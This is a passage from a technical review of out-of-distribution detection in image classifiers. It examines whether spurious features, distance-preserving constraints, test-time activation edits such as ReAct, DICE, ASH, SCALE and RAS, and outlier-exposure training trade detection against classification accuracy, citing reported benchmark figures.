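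Their experiments with real images are stronger evidence against relying on density. They fitted a Gaussian model to the features of a ResNet-50. As they deliberately made its covariance less accurate, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model trained to restore noisy ImageNet images detected wildlife photographs reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

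Li and colleagues establish a limit on detection with the features that ordinary training produces. Apart from the outlier experiment, none of this implies that detection lowers accuracy. The limit can also still allow a useful detector, since an oracle error of 5% corresponds to an AUROC of 95%.

### Shortcuts that make unfamiliar inputs look familiar

Detection can also fail because a network uses too much of the image. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) considers a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbird photographs have water in the background, so the network can use the water as a clue. A photograph of a boat on water contains the same clue, so the detector can fail to flag it even though it shows no bird.

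Their theorem describes this with two groups of features. Invariant features, such as the shape of the beak, have the same relation to the label everywhere. Environmental features, such as the background, vary between environments. Both groups are Gaussian, with means that change sign with the label *y*, and the classifier is linear. If the environments are no more numerous than the environmental features, and their means are linearly independent, some combination *t* of the environmental features is equally informative in every environment. A classifier can use *t* as a shortcut. For an OOD input whose other features say nothing about the label, its probability for class 1 is

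*p*(*y* = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β*t*))

when the two classes are equally common. The constant β measures how informative the shortcut is. Because *t* can take any value, there are OOD inputs for which the classifier has any confidence short of certainty.

Such inputs can have ordinary backgrounds. Suppose β = 1 and *t* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 among waterbirds. The classifier then gives a boat on an average stretch of water an 88% probability of being a waterbird. At *t* = 2.3, which about a tenth of real waterbird photographs exceed, the probability is 99%. The theorem proves that these inputs exist, but not that they are common or that a detector would rank them above real birds, whose own features usually raise the classifier's confidence as well.

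The experiments suggest the problem is common in practice. Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs and tested them on scenes of land and water without birds. The energy score had an FPR95 of 59.9% when bird and background were uncorrelated, 74.2% when 70% of birds appeared against their usual background, and 74.4% when 90% did. The results varied by about 12 percentage points between runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, which is good evidence that the background was responsible.

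Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score solved part of the problem without changing the network. At the 70% setting, this reduced FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% on OOD images with unrelated backgrounds. The features evidently held much information that was not apparent in the logits. However, the Mahalanobis score still accepted 69.4% of the land and water scenes.

In this model, improving detection can reduce accuracy. Suppose the bird and the background are equally good clues, and for each clue the two class means lie one standard deviation either side of the midpoint. A classifier that uses only the bird is 84.1% accurate, and one that uses both is 92.1% accurate. Forcing the network to ignore the background would make boats less likely to pass as waterbirds, but it would reduce accuracy by eight percentage points on ordinary photographs, where the background remains a good clue. A system could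 avoid this loss by using both clues for the label and only the bird for the detection score, but one cannot tell from the training labels which features belong to the bird.

### What it costs to keep the extra information

The opposite remedy is to make the network keep information that it would otherwise discard. This could reduce accuracy because the extra information may be irrelevant to the label, a risk that *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* describes. This is the strongest theoretical argument for a conflict between detection and classification, since the same change that would improve detection could reduce accuracy.

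A network can avoid the conflict in the two-number example by keeping both numbers as features, *z* = (*x*₁, *x*₂), and giving *x*₂ a weight of zero in its final layer. Its labels are then the same as before, and a distance score easily detects (1, 1000). But the network has to learn that zero from a limited number of examples, in which *x*₂ will correlate slightly with the label by chance. If *x*₂ ended up with a twentieth of the weight of *x*₁, the labels of about 1.6% of ordinary inputs would change. With a hundred irrelevant features of that weight, about 15% would change. More data or better training can reduce this effect, so keeping irrelevant features may lower accuracy but doesn't have to.

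For real networks, the usual way to enforce sensitivity is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps distances between features in proportion to distances between inputs:

*K*_L ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *K*_U ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The lower bound prevents the network from giving (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same features. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) explains how residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can provide both. If *f*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*), and *g* multiplies distances by at most *L*, where *L* < 1, then *f* multiplies them by at least 1 − *L*. Researchers often allow *L* to exceed 1 because this works better in practice, but the lower bound is then no longer guaranteed.

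Constraining features to preserve distances between inputs requires a way to measure those distances. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a good measure is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change most of an image's pixel values without changing anything that matters, so a constraint based on pixel distance may preserve irrelevant differences along with relevant ones.

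Early results showed a small loss of accuracy. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* introduced DUQ, a classifier that labels an image by its distance from a central point for each class. It also added a penalty that keeps these distances sensitive to changes in the input. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and raised the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers from 86.1% to 92.7%. An ordinary softmax classifier had 94.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 90.6%, so much of the gain only brought DUQ up to the softmax classifier's level. On pictures of clothing, a mild penalty left accuracy at 92.4% and slightly improved the detection of handwritten digits. The strongest penalty reduced accuracy to 91.9% and made detection worse than it was without a penalty.

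In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give the best reply to the sensitivity argument. They used residual connections with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and kept the ordinary softmax classifier for the labels. After training, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and used the density as the detection score. The table compares their networks with ordinary ones of almost the same design, averaged over 25 runs. The AUROC is for detecting house numbers with networks trained on CIFAR-10, and Tiny ImageNet images with networks trained on CIFAR-100.

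| Training set | Network and score | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, softmax entropy | 95.98 | 94.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constrained, feature density | 95.97 | 97.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, softmax entropy | 80.26 | 81.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Constrained, feature density | 80.98 | 83.13 |

The accuracy figures show that a network can become more sensitive without a measurable loss of accuracy. The detection figures are harder to interpret, because the score changed along with the network. The constraint may also change little in networks that already have residual connections. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that these connections provide most of the protection against losing features.

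A similar doubt applies to a result in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021). One classifier had 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but an AUROC of 49.8% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. The constrained version had 95.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 95.9%, but it also used a residual network instead of an older type of network, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the constraint.

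*Beyond the Class Subspace* trains the classifier to predict both the label and what remains of DINOv2's features after removing the part that separates the classes. With the Mahalanobis score set to catch 95% of images from other domains, the share of familiar images it wrongly rejected fell from 25.6% to 13.9% on average over eight datasets. Comparing the best of three runs, accuracy rose on five datasets, including from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks. DINOv2 had learned from far more images than the rock classifier, which may explain much of that gain. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses, and Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest that the extra task may have interfered with the fine distinctions between poses.

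## What happens when activations are edited at test time

Editing the features before computing the detection score can often improve on the energy score without retraining the network. Because the trained weights stay fixed, researchers can vary the strength of the edit and hold everything else constant, which makes these the cleanest experiments on whether better detection reduces accuracy. The reported accuracy losses occur when the system uses the edited features to predict the label as well as to compute the score.

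### Clipping large activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) makes the simplest edit. It replaces each penultimate feature *h* with min(*h*, *c*), passes the clipped features through the usual final layer, and computes a score, normally the energy, from the resulting logits. The limit *c* is a percentile of the feature values on ID images, such as the 90th.

Clipping helps because OOD images tend to give a few features unusually large values, which inflate the logits. Sun and colleagues model a feature as a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values replaced by zero. Clipping then lowers its average by

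σφ((*c* − μ)/σ) − (*c* − μ)[1 − Φ((*c* − μ)/σ)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With μ = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the reduction is 0.04 when σ is 0.5 and 0.20 when σ is 1. Features vary more on OOD images, so those images lose more of their score.

Sun and colleagues trace some of this variation to batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using averages from the training data. When they recomputed the averages from a batch of OOD wildlife photographs, the AUROC for detecting those photographs rose from 89.95% to 99.59%. ReAct reached 96.22%. A detector in real use can't do this, because it would need a batch of images already known to be OOD.

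ID images also have some features above *c*, and clipping these can change the label. Suppose an image has features (3, 1), the first class has the logit *h*₁ and the second has 1.5*h*₂. The logits are 3 and 1.5, so the label is the first class. Clipping at 1 turns the features into (1, 1) and the logits into 1 and 1.5, and the label switches to the second class. In general, clipping reduces the lead of class *i* over class *j* by

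Σₖ (*w*ᵢₖ − *w*ⱼₖ) max(*h*ₖ − *c*, 0)

and *j* overtakes *i* when this exceeds the lead. In the example the lead is 1.5 and clipping removes 2. Labels that depend on a few very large features are the most exposed.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet as the clipping limit falls. Accuracy is for labels predicted from the clipped features, and the detection figures are averages over four OOD sets.

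| Percentile | Limit *c* | ID accuracy (%) | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 75.08 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 75.12 | 44.57 | 90.45 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 74.76 | 35.39 | 92.39 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 73.75 | 31.43 | 92.95 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 72.91 | 34.08 | 92.05 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 71.93 | 41.51 | 89.54 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 67.14 | 74.62 | 74.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.22 | 74.70 | 57.55 |

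Clipping activations at the 95th percentile gives most of the improvement in detection, lowering FPR95 by 23 points while reducing accuracy by only 0.32 points. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowers FPR95 by another four points and accuracy by one more. Heavier clipping makes both worse. At the 65th percentile, the detector accepts more OOD images than it did without clipping, and accuracy is almost eight points lower.

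Accuracy falls by 1.33 points at the 90th percentile, which is 665 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. This is a net figure, so more than 665 predictions may have changed.

Later papers report different accuracy losses for ReAct. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) report that ReAct lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75%, a loss of 2.38 points. ReAct's own table also gives 73.75%, but its baseline is 75.08%. An accuracy loss from editing is meaningful only when both figures come from the same test, and here that loss is 1.33 points. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) report 76.18% for an unedited ResNet-50 and 75.58% with ReAct, a loss of 0.60 points.

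Xu and colleagues' figures also confirm that the 76.18% listed for ReAct in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues is the unedited classifier's accuracy.

### Dropping weights

*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) edits the final layer instead of the features. It computes each weight's average contribution to a logit by multiplying the weight by the average value of its feature on training images. A weight of 0.5 on a feature that averages 2 contributes 1, while a weight of 3 on a feature that averages 0.1 contributes 0.3. DICE keeps the weights with the largest contributions, sets the others to zero, and computes the energy from the new logits. Setting a weight to zero removes its term from the logit, so the logits of OOD images vary less. If the terms are independent, the variance of a logit falls by the sum of the variances of the removed terms.

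On ImageNet, dropping 10% of the weights reduced FPR95 from 58.41% to 40.25% and accuracy from 75.20% to 73.38%. Dropping 70% gave better results than dropping 10%, with an FPR95 of 34.75% and an accuracy of 73.82%. Both measures became much worse only at 99%, where FPR95 rose to 75.79% and accuracy fell to 63.28%.

Over most of the range, therefore, all of the accuracy loss comes from dropping the first tenth of the weights. DICE ranks contributions by signed value, not magnitude, so it first drops the weights with the most negative contributions. These weights provide evidence against a class, which a classifier with a thousand classes may need to separate similar ones. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, dropping 70% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.50% to 94.35%.

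*Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) removes the most and least sensitive weights, and does the same with whole features. A weight's sensitivity is the average size of the energy's gradient with respect to that weight. For a weight in the final layer, this gradient is the feature's value times the class's probability, apart from the sign. The most sensitive weights in that layer therefore connect strong features to the classes that the network predicts from them.

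Accuracy depends much more on the most sensitive weights than on the least sensitive ones. Removing the least sensitive 40% lowered accuracy from 76.13% to 75.06%, while removing the most sensitive 1% lowered it to 71.60%, and removing the most sensitive 5% lowered it to 56.37%. Yet removing a few highly sensitive weights clearly helps detection, and Chen and colleagues recommend removing the top 0.5% to 3%. The complete method reached an FPR95 of 25.93%, better than ReAct or DICE. Using the resulting logits for both tasks therefore improves detection but lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues avoid this conflict by classifying with the original final layer, so they leave accuracy out of their main comparison.

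### Pruning and rescaling features

ASH, the method of Djurisic and colleagues, removes small activations where ReAct limits large ones. For each image it finds a chosen percentile of that image's own features and sets every feature below it to zero. The three versions differ in what they do with the rest. Suppose the features are (4, 3, 2, 1) and ASH prunes half of them:

- ASH-P leaves the survivors alone, which gives (4, 3, 0, 0).
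- ASH-B sets each survivor to the original total divided by the number of survivors. The total is 10, so the result is (5, 5, 0, 0).
- ASH-S multiplies the survivors by exp(*r*), where *r* is the total before pruning divided by the total after it. Here *r* is 10/7 and the factor is 4.17, which gives (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0).

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, pruning 65% of the features with ASH-P or ASH-S lowered accuracy only from 76.13% to 76.01%. Accuracy fell to 74.98% with 90% pruned and to about 65% with 99% pruned. Detection with ASH-S improved as pruning rose from 70% to 90%, with FPR95 falling from 31.64% to 22.80%, but it worsened at 99%, where FPR95 was 40.49%. As with ReAct, a moderate edit improves detection but lowers accuracy somewhat, and an extreme edit harms both.

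ASH-B behaves differently, because it changes more values when it prunes less. With no pruning, it would set every feature to the same average and make the classifier useless. Its accuracy is highest when it prunes 80% to 90% of the features. In a more extreme test, Djurisic and colleagues pruned 90% of the features and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. Accuracy was still 73.51%, so most labels in this network depend much more on which features survive than on their exact values.

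Djurisic and colleagues plot AUROC against accuracy for all these methods. MSP, ODIN and energy don't edit activations, so they keep the classifier's full accuracy of 76.13%, with AUROCs of 81.99%, 85.41% and 86.17%. ReAct raises AUROC to 92.95% but lowers accuracy to 73.75%. ASH-S with 90% pruning beats ReAct on both measures, with an AUROC of 95.12% and an accuracy of 74.98%.

The plot is somewhat unfair to ReAct because it compares ReAct's accuracy with a baseline higher than its own. Against its own baseline, ReAct would lose 0.32 points at the 95th percentile, less than the 1.15 points ASH-S loses at 90% pruning. ASH-S would still detect OOD images better. The more important assumption is that each method must produce its label and score from the same logits.

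### Taking the label from the original features

Sun and colleagues note in the ReAct paper that once the detector has accepted an image, the system can classify it with the original features, which guarantees the original label. Sun and Li say the same of DICE. This moves every method on the plot to the line of full accuracy, leaving only differences in detection. The edit can still change accuracy on the images that remain after rejection.

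The extra computation is one more pass through the final layer. In a ResNet-50, that layer multiplies 2,048 features by weights for 1,000 classes, which takes about two million multiplications. A pass through the whole network takes roughly four billion, so the second pass adds about 0.05%. The system can skip this pass for images it rejects. DICE has to store which weights to drop, but it doesn't need a second network.

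Djurisic and colleagues object in principle to a "cumbersome parallel setup" for the two tasks, and present ASH's single pipeline for both as an advantage. A single pipeline is simpler to build and maintain, and it prevents the mistake of reading the label from the wrong logits. But the objection is weak for edits to the penultimate features, because any system that can edit the features already has the originals. Skipping the second pass with ASH-S at 90% pruning also gives 575 fewer correct labels per 50,000 images.

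The objection is stronger when the edit comes earlier in the network, because the system must then repeat every later layer to recover the original label. Djurisic and colleagues tested edits at different depths of a ResNet-50, which has four main blocks of layers. With ASH-P at 90% pruning, accuracy fell to 28.57% when the edit came at the end of the first block and to 62.78% at the end of the second. FPR95 was 93.55% and 70.45%, both worse than without any edit. At the end of the fourth block, ASH-S kept more accuracy than at the penultimate features (75.83% against 74.98%) but had a higher FPR95 (34.69% against 22.80%). Editing the penultimate features therefore gives the best detection and also requires the least computation for the second pass.

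### Multiplying every feature by the same factor

Xu and colleagues looked for an edit that would not need the remedy. Their method, SCALE, multiplies every feature by the same factor as ASH-S, *s* = exp(*r*), but prunes nothing. Here *r* is the total of all the features divided by the total of the largest ones, usually the top 15%. ID images tend to have a larger *r*, so their energy scores rise more.

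Xu and colleagues say that SCALE cannot change the label because it multiplies all the features equally. This is true only if the final layer's constants, its biases, do not interfere. The features pass through the layer as *v* = *Wz* + *b*, and SCALE multiplies *z* but not *b*. The lead of class *i* over class *j* therefore becomes

*s*(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ) − (*s* − 1)(*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)

If all the biases are equal, the second term disappears and the order of the classes stays the same. Otherwise the label can change. Suppose the features contribute 2.0 to one class and 2.1 to another, and the biases are 0.3 and 0. The original logits are 2.3 and 2.1. With *s* = 4 they become 8.3 and 8.4, so the prediction changes to the second class. This fits Mattei and Loureiro's theorem, since SCALE in effect adds a different amount to each logit.

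The risk is small when no feature is negative. Then *s* is at least *e*, about 2.72, and the top class can lose its place only if its lead in the original logits is smaller than its advantage in bias. Djurisic and colleagues' results suggest that this seldom matters in a ResNet-50. ASH-P and ASH-S differ only by the factor *s*, and they had the same accuracy at every pruning level. Xu and colleagues likewise report an accuracy of 76.18% both with and without SCALE. Another table in their paper gives 76.13% for the same network with SCALE, so one of the figures may be a baseline carried over from elsewhere.

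Scaling an earlier layer can reduce accuracy far more, because many later layers add their own constants. At the end of the third block, switching from ASH-P to ASH-S reduced accuracy from 75.36% to 5.21%.

Later papers deal with the bias more carefully. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) computes a similar factor from the features but multiplies the logits by it. This scales the bias too, so any positive factor preserves the predicted class. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scales the features and states that the predicted class stays the same if the bias is zero.

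Dropping the pruning step improved detection as well. On ImageNet's near-OOD images, SCALE had an AUROC of 81.36%, compared with 79.63% for ASH-S and 75.89% for energy. *AdaSCALE* (2025), an adaptive successor, reports further gains over SCALE on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Xu and colleagues explain SCALE's improvement with a proof that pruning harms detection and scaling helps it if features have a higher mean relative to their standard deviation on ID images than on OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana checked this condition on four standard benchmark set-ups in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and found that it failed on three.

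They also identified a more serious problem. In many newer networks, including vision transformers, penultimate features can be negative, so their sum may be near or below zero, and *r* then no longer measures what SCALE uses it for. The bias also becomes a greater risk. If *r* were −5, SCALE would multiply every feature by 0.007, and the label would depend almost entirely on which class had the largest bias.

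### Replacing activations by rank

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), keeps the ranking of an image's features but discards their values. Before deployment, it sorts each training image's features from largest to smallest and averages across images at each rank to produce one reference list for the whole network. For a new image, it replaces the largest feature with the first number on the list, the second largest with the second, and so on. With a reference list of (4, 2, 1), the features (1, 9, 3) become (1, 4, 2). The system then computes the energy or another score as usual. RAS has no strength setting to tune, and it works with negative features.

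The table combines their accuracy and detection results. AUROC is an average over near-OOD and far-OOD images, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. ReAct and SCALE had an advantage because their settings were tuned on separate OOD images.

| Training set and network | Accuracy, unedited (%) | Accuracy, RAS (%) | AUROC, energy (%) | AUROC, ReAct (%) | AUROC, SCALE (%) | AUROC, RAS (%) |
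|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.06 | 95.03 | 90.00 | 89.31 | 85.18 | 90.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.25 | 77.26 | 80.15 | 80.52 | 81.29 | 82.09 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 86.37 | 86.16 | 87.51 | 88.13 | 90.29 | 89.51 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.17 | 76.04 | 84.03 | 87.15 | 90.42 | 86.55 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 77.80 | 77.73 | 76.76 | 84.27 | 59.05 | 83.78 |
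| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 82.11 | 82.15 | 69.36 | 77.87 | 60.10 | 83.31 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 83.74 | 83.71 | 59.36 | 80.85 | 65.22 | 84.86 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 81.14 | 81.14 | 72.35 | 79.12 | 68.64 | 81.48 |

SCALE is the best of these four methods on ResNet-50 but does worse than the plain energy score on four of the other networks. RAS improves on energy in every row. The training method can also matter, and Krumpl and colleagues examine its effect by comparing training strategies. A detector chosen for its results on ResNet-50 therefore needs to be retested on the network it will be used with.

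The largest loss of accuracy with RAS is 0.21 points, on ImageNet-200, and on two networks accuracy rises slightly. This is much better than ReAct at its best detection setting, and it agrees with the earlier experiment in which random values left most labels intact. But RAS can still change a label. In the two-feature example used for ReAct, a reference list of (1.2, 1) would turn the features (3, 1) into (1.2, 1). The logits would become 1.2 and 1.5, and the label would change as it does with clipping. A system that needs exactly the original labels must still run the original features through the final layer.

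## What happens when the classifier is retrained to detect outliers

Retraining changes the classifier's weights, so the system can recover the original label only if it keeps a copy of the old network. A system that edits activations doesn't need a copy because it leaves the trained weights unchanged. In experiments that train networks with and without a detection objective, adding the objective lowers accuracy in some cases and raises it in others, and many of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

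### Two losses for outliers

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* trains the classifier on ordinary labelled images *x* and outliers *x̃* together. For *K* classes, the loss is

−log *p*_y(*x*) + λ · [−(1/*K*) Σₖ log *p*ₖ(*x̃*)]

averaged over the images. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the second is a cross-entropy with a uniform target. For an outlier with probabilities (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), the second term before weighting is 1.89. At 0.25 each, it would fall to its minimum of 1.39.

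In the image experiments, λ was 0.5. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. Most networks had already been trained to classify, and were then trained for ten more epochs (passes through the training set) with the new loss.

The outliers have to be varied. A network trained with noisy copies of its training images as outliers memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. A CIFAR-100 network trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly improved either.

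Liu and colleagues instead act on the energy *E*, which should be low for familiar images:

−log *p*_y(*x*) + λ · [max(0, *E*(*x*) − *m*_in)² + max(0, *m*_out − *E*(*x̃*))²]

The two extra terms are squared hinges, which are zero on one side of a margin and grow quadratically on the other. For CIFAR-10, λ was 0.1, *m*_in was −23 and *m*_out was −5. The main text of the paper swaps the ranges for the two margins, but its appendix gives them correctly. A familiar image with an energy of −20 adds 9 to the bracket, while one at −25 adds nothing. An outlier at −7 adds 4, and one at −3 adds nothing.

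### What happened to accuracy

The table shows the percent accuracy of networks trained with Outlier Exposure, with energy training, and with neither. Of the networks trained with either loss, the fine-tuned ones started from a trained classifier, while the others had outliers in their training from the beginning.

| Source | Training set | Training | Ordinary | Outlier Exposure | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
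| *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* | CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned | 94.84 | 94.73 | – |
| *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* | CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 94.84 | 95.74 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned | 94.84 | 94.68 | 95.13 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned | 75.96 | 75.70 | 75.42 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned | 95.11 | 95.23 | 95.88 |
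| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 95.11 | 94.88 | 94.13 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | From scratch | 76.01 | 75.82 | 75.75 |

Most of these changes are tiny. Each CIFAR test set has 10,000 images, so the rise in error from 5.16% to 5.27% in the first row is a net loss of 11 correct labels. Energy fine-tuning gained 29 correct labels on CIFAR-10 and lost 54 on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once, and differences of this size could easily change with another random seed. They also give the CIFAR-10 error as 4.87% in their table but 4.98% in their text.

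The improvement in detection was much larger. Energy fine-tuning cut FPR95 about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100. In the original Outlier Exposure experiment on CIFAR-10, catching 95% of OOD images meant rejecting 34.9% of familiar images before fine-tuning and 9.5% afterwards. Training from scratch lowered this to 6.2% and also gave the best accuracy, so there was no trade-off between detection and accuracy on that network.

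Retraining improved the detection of near-OOD images much less. For a CIFAR-100 network, catching 95% of CIFAR-10 images meant rejecting 64.9% of familiar images before Outlier Exposure and 62.1% after it. Retraining also doesn't always detect outliers better than a score computed from the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.0% for the Mahalanobis score with the unmodified network, lower than the 58.1% for Outlier Exposure.

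*Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* shows more clearly how much the effect varies. It tests Outlier Exposure on two network designs and four training sets, with five training runs for each. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training set | DenseNet, ordinary | DenseNet, Outlier Exposure | Wide ResNet, ordinary | Wide ResNet, Outlier Exposure |
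|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.13 | 94.99 | 95.54 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.94 | 75.93 | 79.28 | 76.58 |
| House numbers | 96.36 | 96.49 | 96.67 | 96.69 |
| Food-101 | 42.42 | 46.88 | 44.92 | 45.00 |

The 2.7-point loss on CIFAR-100 and the 4.5-point gain on Food-101 are far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The Food-101 photographs had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and the ordinary networks labelled fewer than half of them correctly. Extra photographs may have helped the DenseNet learn more general features, but the experiment did not test this.

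On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell in all six comparisons across the two tables. One possible reason is that some of the outliers belonged to known classes. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that auxiliary outlier sets often contain quite a few in-distribution images. The CIFAR images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and removing them from that collection can leave other photographs of the same classes, such as bicycles. Outlier Exposure then trains the network to make uncertain predictions on a class it also has to recognise. CIFAR-100's hundred classes would overlap with the collection more than CIFAR-10's ten, but none of these experiments measured the overlap.

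### Why the experiments disagree

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* found that training from scratch raised accuracy and fine-tuning slightly lowered it, while Wu and colleagues found the reverse. They credit the small learning rate used in fine-tuning with protecting accuracy, but their starting rate of 0.01 was ten times the rate in the earlier experiment, where accuracy fell. The two groups also used different learning-rate schedules and Wide ResNets of different sizes, so the conflict can't be traced to any one choice.

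Fine-tuning also gives the network ten more epochs of training, which could change its accuracy even without outliers. A fair control would be to train the ordinary network for ten more epochs on the same ID images. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues include that control in their accuracy tables, so some of the gains from fine-tuning may come from the extra training.

The small losses partly reflect how researchers chose λ. For Outlier Exposure, they deliberately picked a value that had a negligible effect on accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested larger values in networks trained from scratch. Multiplying λ by nine lowered accuracy from 94.88% to 94.10% and also worsened detection, raising FPR95 from 4.03% to 6.04%.

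### Do the two losses pull against classification?

Wu and colleagues propose three mechanisms by which outlier training could harm accuracy. They call the first a contradictory gradient. Ordinary training raises only the logit of the correct class. The gradient of the uniform-target loss with respect to an outlier's logit *v*ᵢ is

*p*ᵢ − 1/*K*

(Their formula has an extra factor of *K*, which does not affect the signs.) For the outlier with probabilities (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), the gradient is (0.45, −0.10, −0.15, −0.20). Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, so it lowers the first and raises the other three, although the outlier belongs to none of those classes. Raising the outlier's energy instead lowers all four logits, because it means lowering log Σₖ exp(*v*ₖ), whose gradient is *p*ᵢ, or (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05).

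This difference matters less for accuracy than it appears to. Suppose a training step of size η changes only the final layer, and the outlier has features *z̃*. For an ID image with features *z*, the lead of the first class over the second then changes by

−η(*g*₁ − *g*₂) *z̃*ᵀ*z*

where *g* is the gradient. With the uniform target, *g*₁ − *g*₂ is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. With the energy term, it is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. The two gradients differ by the same amount, 1/*K*, for every class, so they have the same effect on the order of the classes. Raising three logits instead of lowering all four changes the energy but not the label.

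The formula also shows a conflict in both losses, since each reduces the first class's lead on any ID image whose features resemble the outlier's. If the first class is cat and the outlier is a fox, a training step on the outlier makes the network less sure about cats that look like foxes. If the two feature vectors are orthogonal, *z̃*ᵀ*z* is zero and the step does no harm. The earlier layers can reduce the conflict by learning to give foxes and cats different features.

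Wu and colleagues also find that energy training produces contradictory gradients on ID images. They write the loss without margins, so its extra ID term always lowers the energy by raising every logit, while cross-entropy lowers the logits of the wrong classes. With λ = 0.1, the combined gradient for a wrong class is *p*ᵢ − 0.1*p*ᵢ = 0.9*p*ᵢ, so training still lowers that logit, but 10% more slowly.

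The loss that Liu and colleagues proposed has margins, which change this calculation. When an ID image's energy is above *m*_in, the combined gradient for a wrong class is

[1 − 2λ(*E*(*x*) − *m*_in)] *p*ᵢ

and when the energy is at or below the margin, it is just *p*ᵢ. An ID image with an energy of −25 is therefore unaffected by the term, contrary to what the version without margins implies. But Liu and colleagues' own example of an ID image had an energy of −11.19 before fine-tuning. With *m*_in = −23, its gradient is −1.36*p*ᵢ, so training initially raises the logits of the wrong classes. Cross-entropy takes over again once the energy is within 5 of the margin.

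The criticism is therefore wrong about images below the margin and, early in fine-tuning, understates the conflict for images well above it. Even then, the energy term usually doesn't cause a misclassification, because it raises each logit in proportion to the probability of its class. The top logit rises most, which widens its lead over the others. The term works against the correct label only when the network already ranks a wrong class highest.

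Wu and colleagues also say that energy methods need several thresholds, which suggests they knew about the margins, but their paper does not make clear whether their experiments used them. When they multiplied the weight on the energy loss by three or more, training failed and returned invalid numbers.

### False likelihood and shifting features

The second mechanism, false likelihood, concerns using a logit to measure how typical an image is. Suppose two classes have features centred on (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction. The best linear classifier gives the first class a logit of 2*z*₁ − 2. A typical member of that class, at (2, 0), has a logit of 2, while an outlier at (6, 0) has a logit of 10, even though the class's probability density is about 3,000 times lower there. A logit depends on how far the features lie on one side of a boundary, so it can keep growing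 as they move away from all the training data.

This is a good argument against using logits to detect outliers. It explains lost accuracy less well, since the same linear classifier labels the two known classes as well as possible. Any drop in accuracy would have to come from how a loss based on those logits changes the features.

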